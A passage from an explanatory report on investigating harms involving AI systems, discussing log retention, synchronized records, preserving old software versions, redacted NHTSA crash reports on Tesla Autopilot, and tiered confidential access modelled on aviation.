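| Overrides and other actions | Whether she had turned the overlay off or rejected its advice |
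| Timing of each event | Whether the colour appeared before she decided to cut, and early enough to influence her |

The records have to share one clock. If the timestamps on the overlay's log and the operating-room video differ by three seconds, a colour that appeared after the cut may seem to have appeared before it. The records also have to include what the screen displayed, because it may have failed to show the software's output. At Three Mile Island, a record of the command sent to the valve would have shown that it was a command to close, but not that the valve had stayed open.

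Investigators also need a working copy of the software as it was when the harm occurred, so they can rerun the same inputs and test whether a different design would have prevented it. If the developer has replaced the model and kept no copy, investigators can see what the old model did but may be unable to find out why.

Records must still exist when people need them. The EU AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months, but the Benavides family filed its lawsuit almost two years after the crash. A patient may not learn that AI was involved in an operation until long afterwards. Hospitals and companies should therefore preserve the full record as soon as they learn of a serious injury, without waiting for a claim.

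Even a record that exists can be hard to get. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from McGee's car, and that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. At trial, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of a cover-up. Tesla denies this and notes that the judge rejected the claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Whatever the reason for the delay, the plaintiffs needed a hacker to obtain a record that a car company should be able to produce on request.

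### Crash reports with the details removed

US crash reporting leaves out events that could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Companies do not have to report near-misses, sudden stops, traffic violations or cars that block emergency vehicles, according to a letter to NHTSA from Senators Markey and Blumenthal. The regulator also does not require companies to have their public safety statistics verified.

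The public may see little of a crash report. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold, as confidential business information, the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly claims confidentiality for these crashes. NHTSA's chief counsel reviews the claims, and the senators infer that the agency could reject Tesla's but chooses not to.

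The problem has continued since June 2026. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in crashes where companies' reports listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. They also questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records.

NHTSA receives the full reports and can still investigate a defect, but these redactions prevent researchers, journalists and other drivers from checking its work. They cannot tell from the public version whether several crashes involved the same software, or whether crashes became more common after an update.

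Here, a company's claims over proprietary information do affect physical safety. Companies have a real interest in secrecy. A competitor could use detailed crash records to learn how well each version of a rival's system works, without paying for the testing. Tesla made this argument in 2025 when it opposed the Washington Post's lawsuit seeking the records. Records can also reveal where people drive, and companies may collect less data if they expect every file to become public.

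A software version number is hard to defend as a secret, because owners can see it on their screens. A competitor would value knowing which crashes involved which version, but drivers and researchers need to know that too. Keeping this information secret for a year would protect the company less and less as its software changed, while people might spend that year driving with the faulty version.

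Different people can have different levels of access:

- Accident investigators could see everything, including the old software, under a legal duty to keep trade secrets confidential.
- Courts could let lawyers and independent experts examine confidential records on condition that they do not share them. The EU directive requires courts to protect trade secrets when they order disclosure.
- Approved researchers could analyse detailed records on a secure computer and take away only the results.
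- The public could see a short standard report with the software version, whether the system was on, its warnings, the time of any takeover and the injuries.

Aviation already limits what is disclosed from accident investigations and safety reports. US accident investigators listen to cockpit recordings, but the law prevents them from publishing the audio, so they release transcripts of the relevant parts. NASA also runs a confidential system for pilots and others to report mistakes, and removes their names before sharing the lessons. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent new ones, not to assign blame.

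This kind of confidentiality can encourage people to be honest about their mistakes, but it should not leave an injured person without evidence. Investigators can keep a surgeon's interview out of court and still give the patient the software's log, because the log existed before the investigation and does not depend on anyone's willingness to talk.
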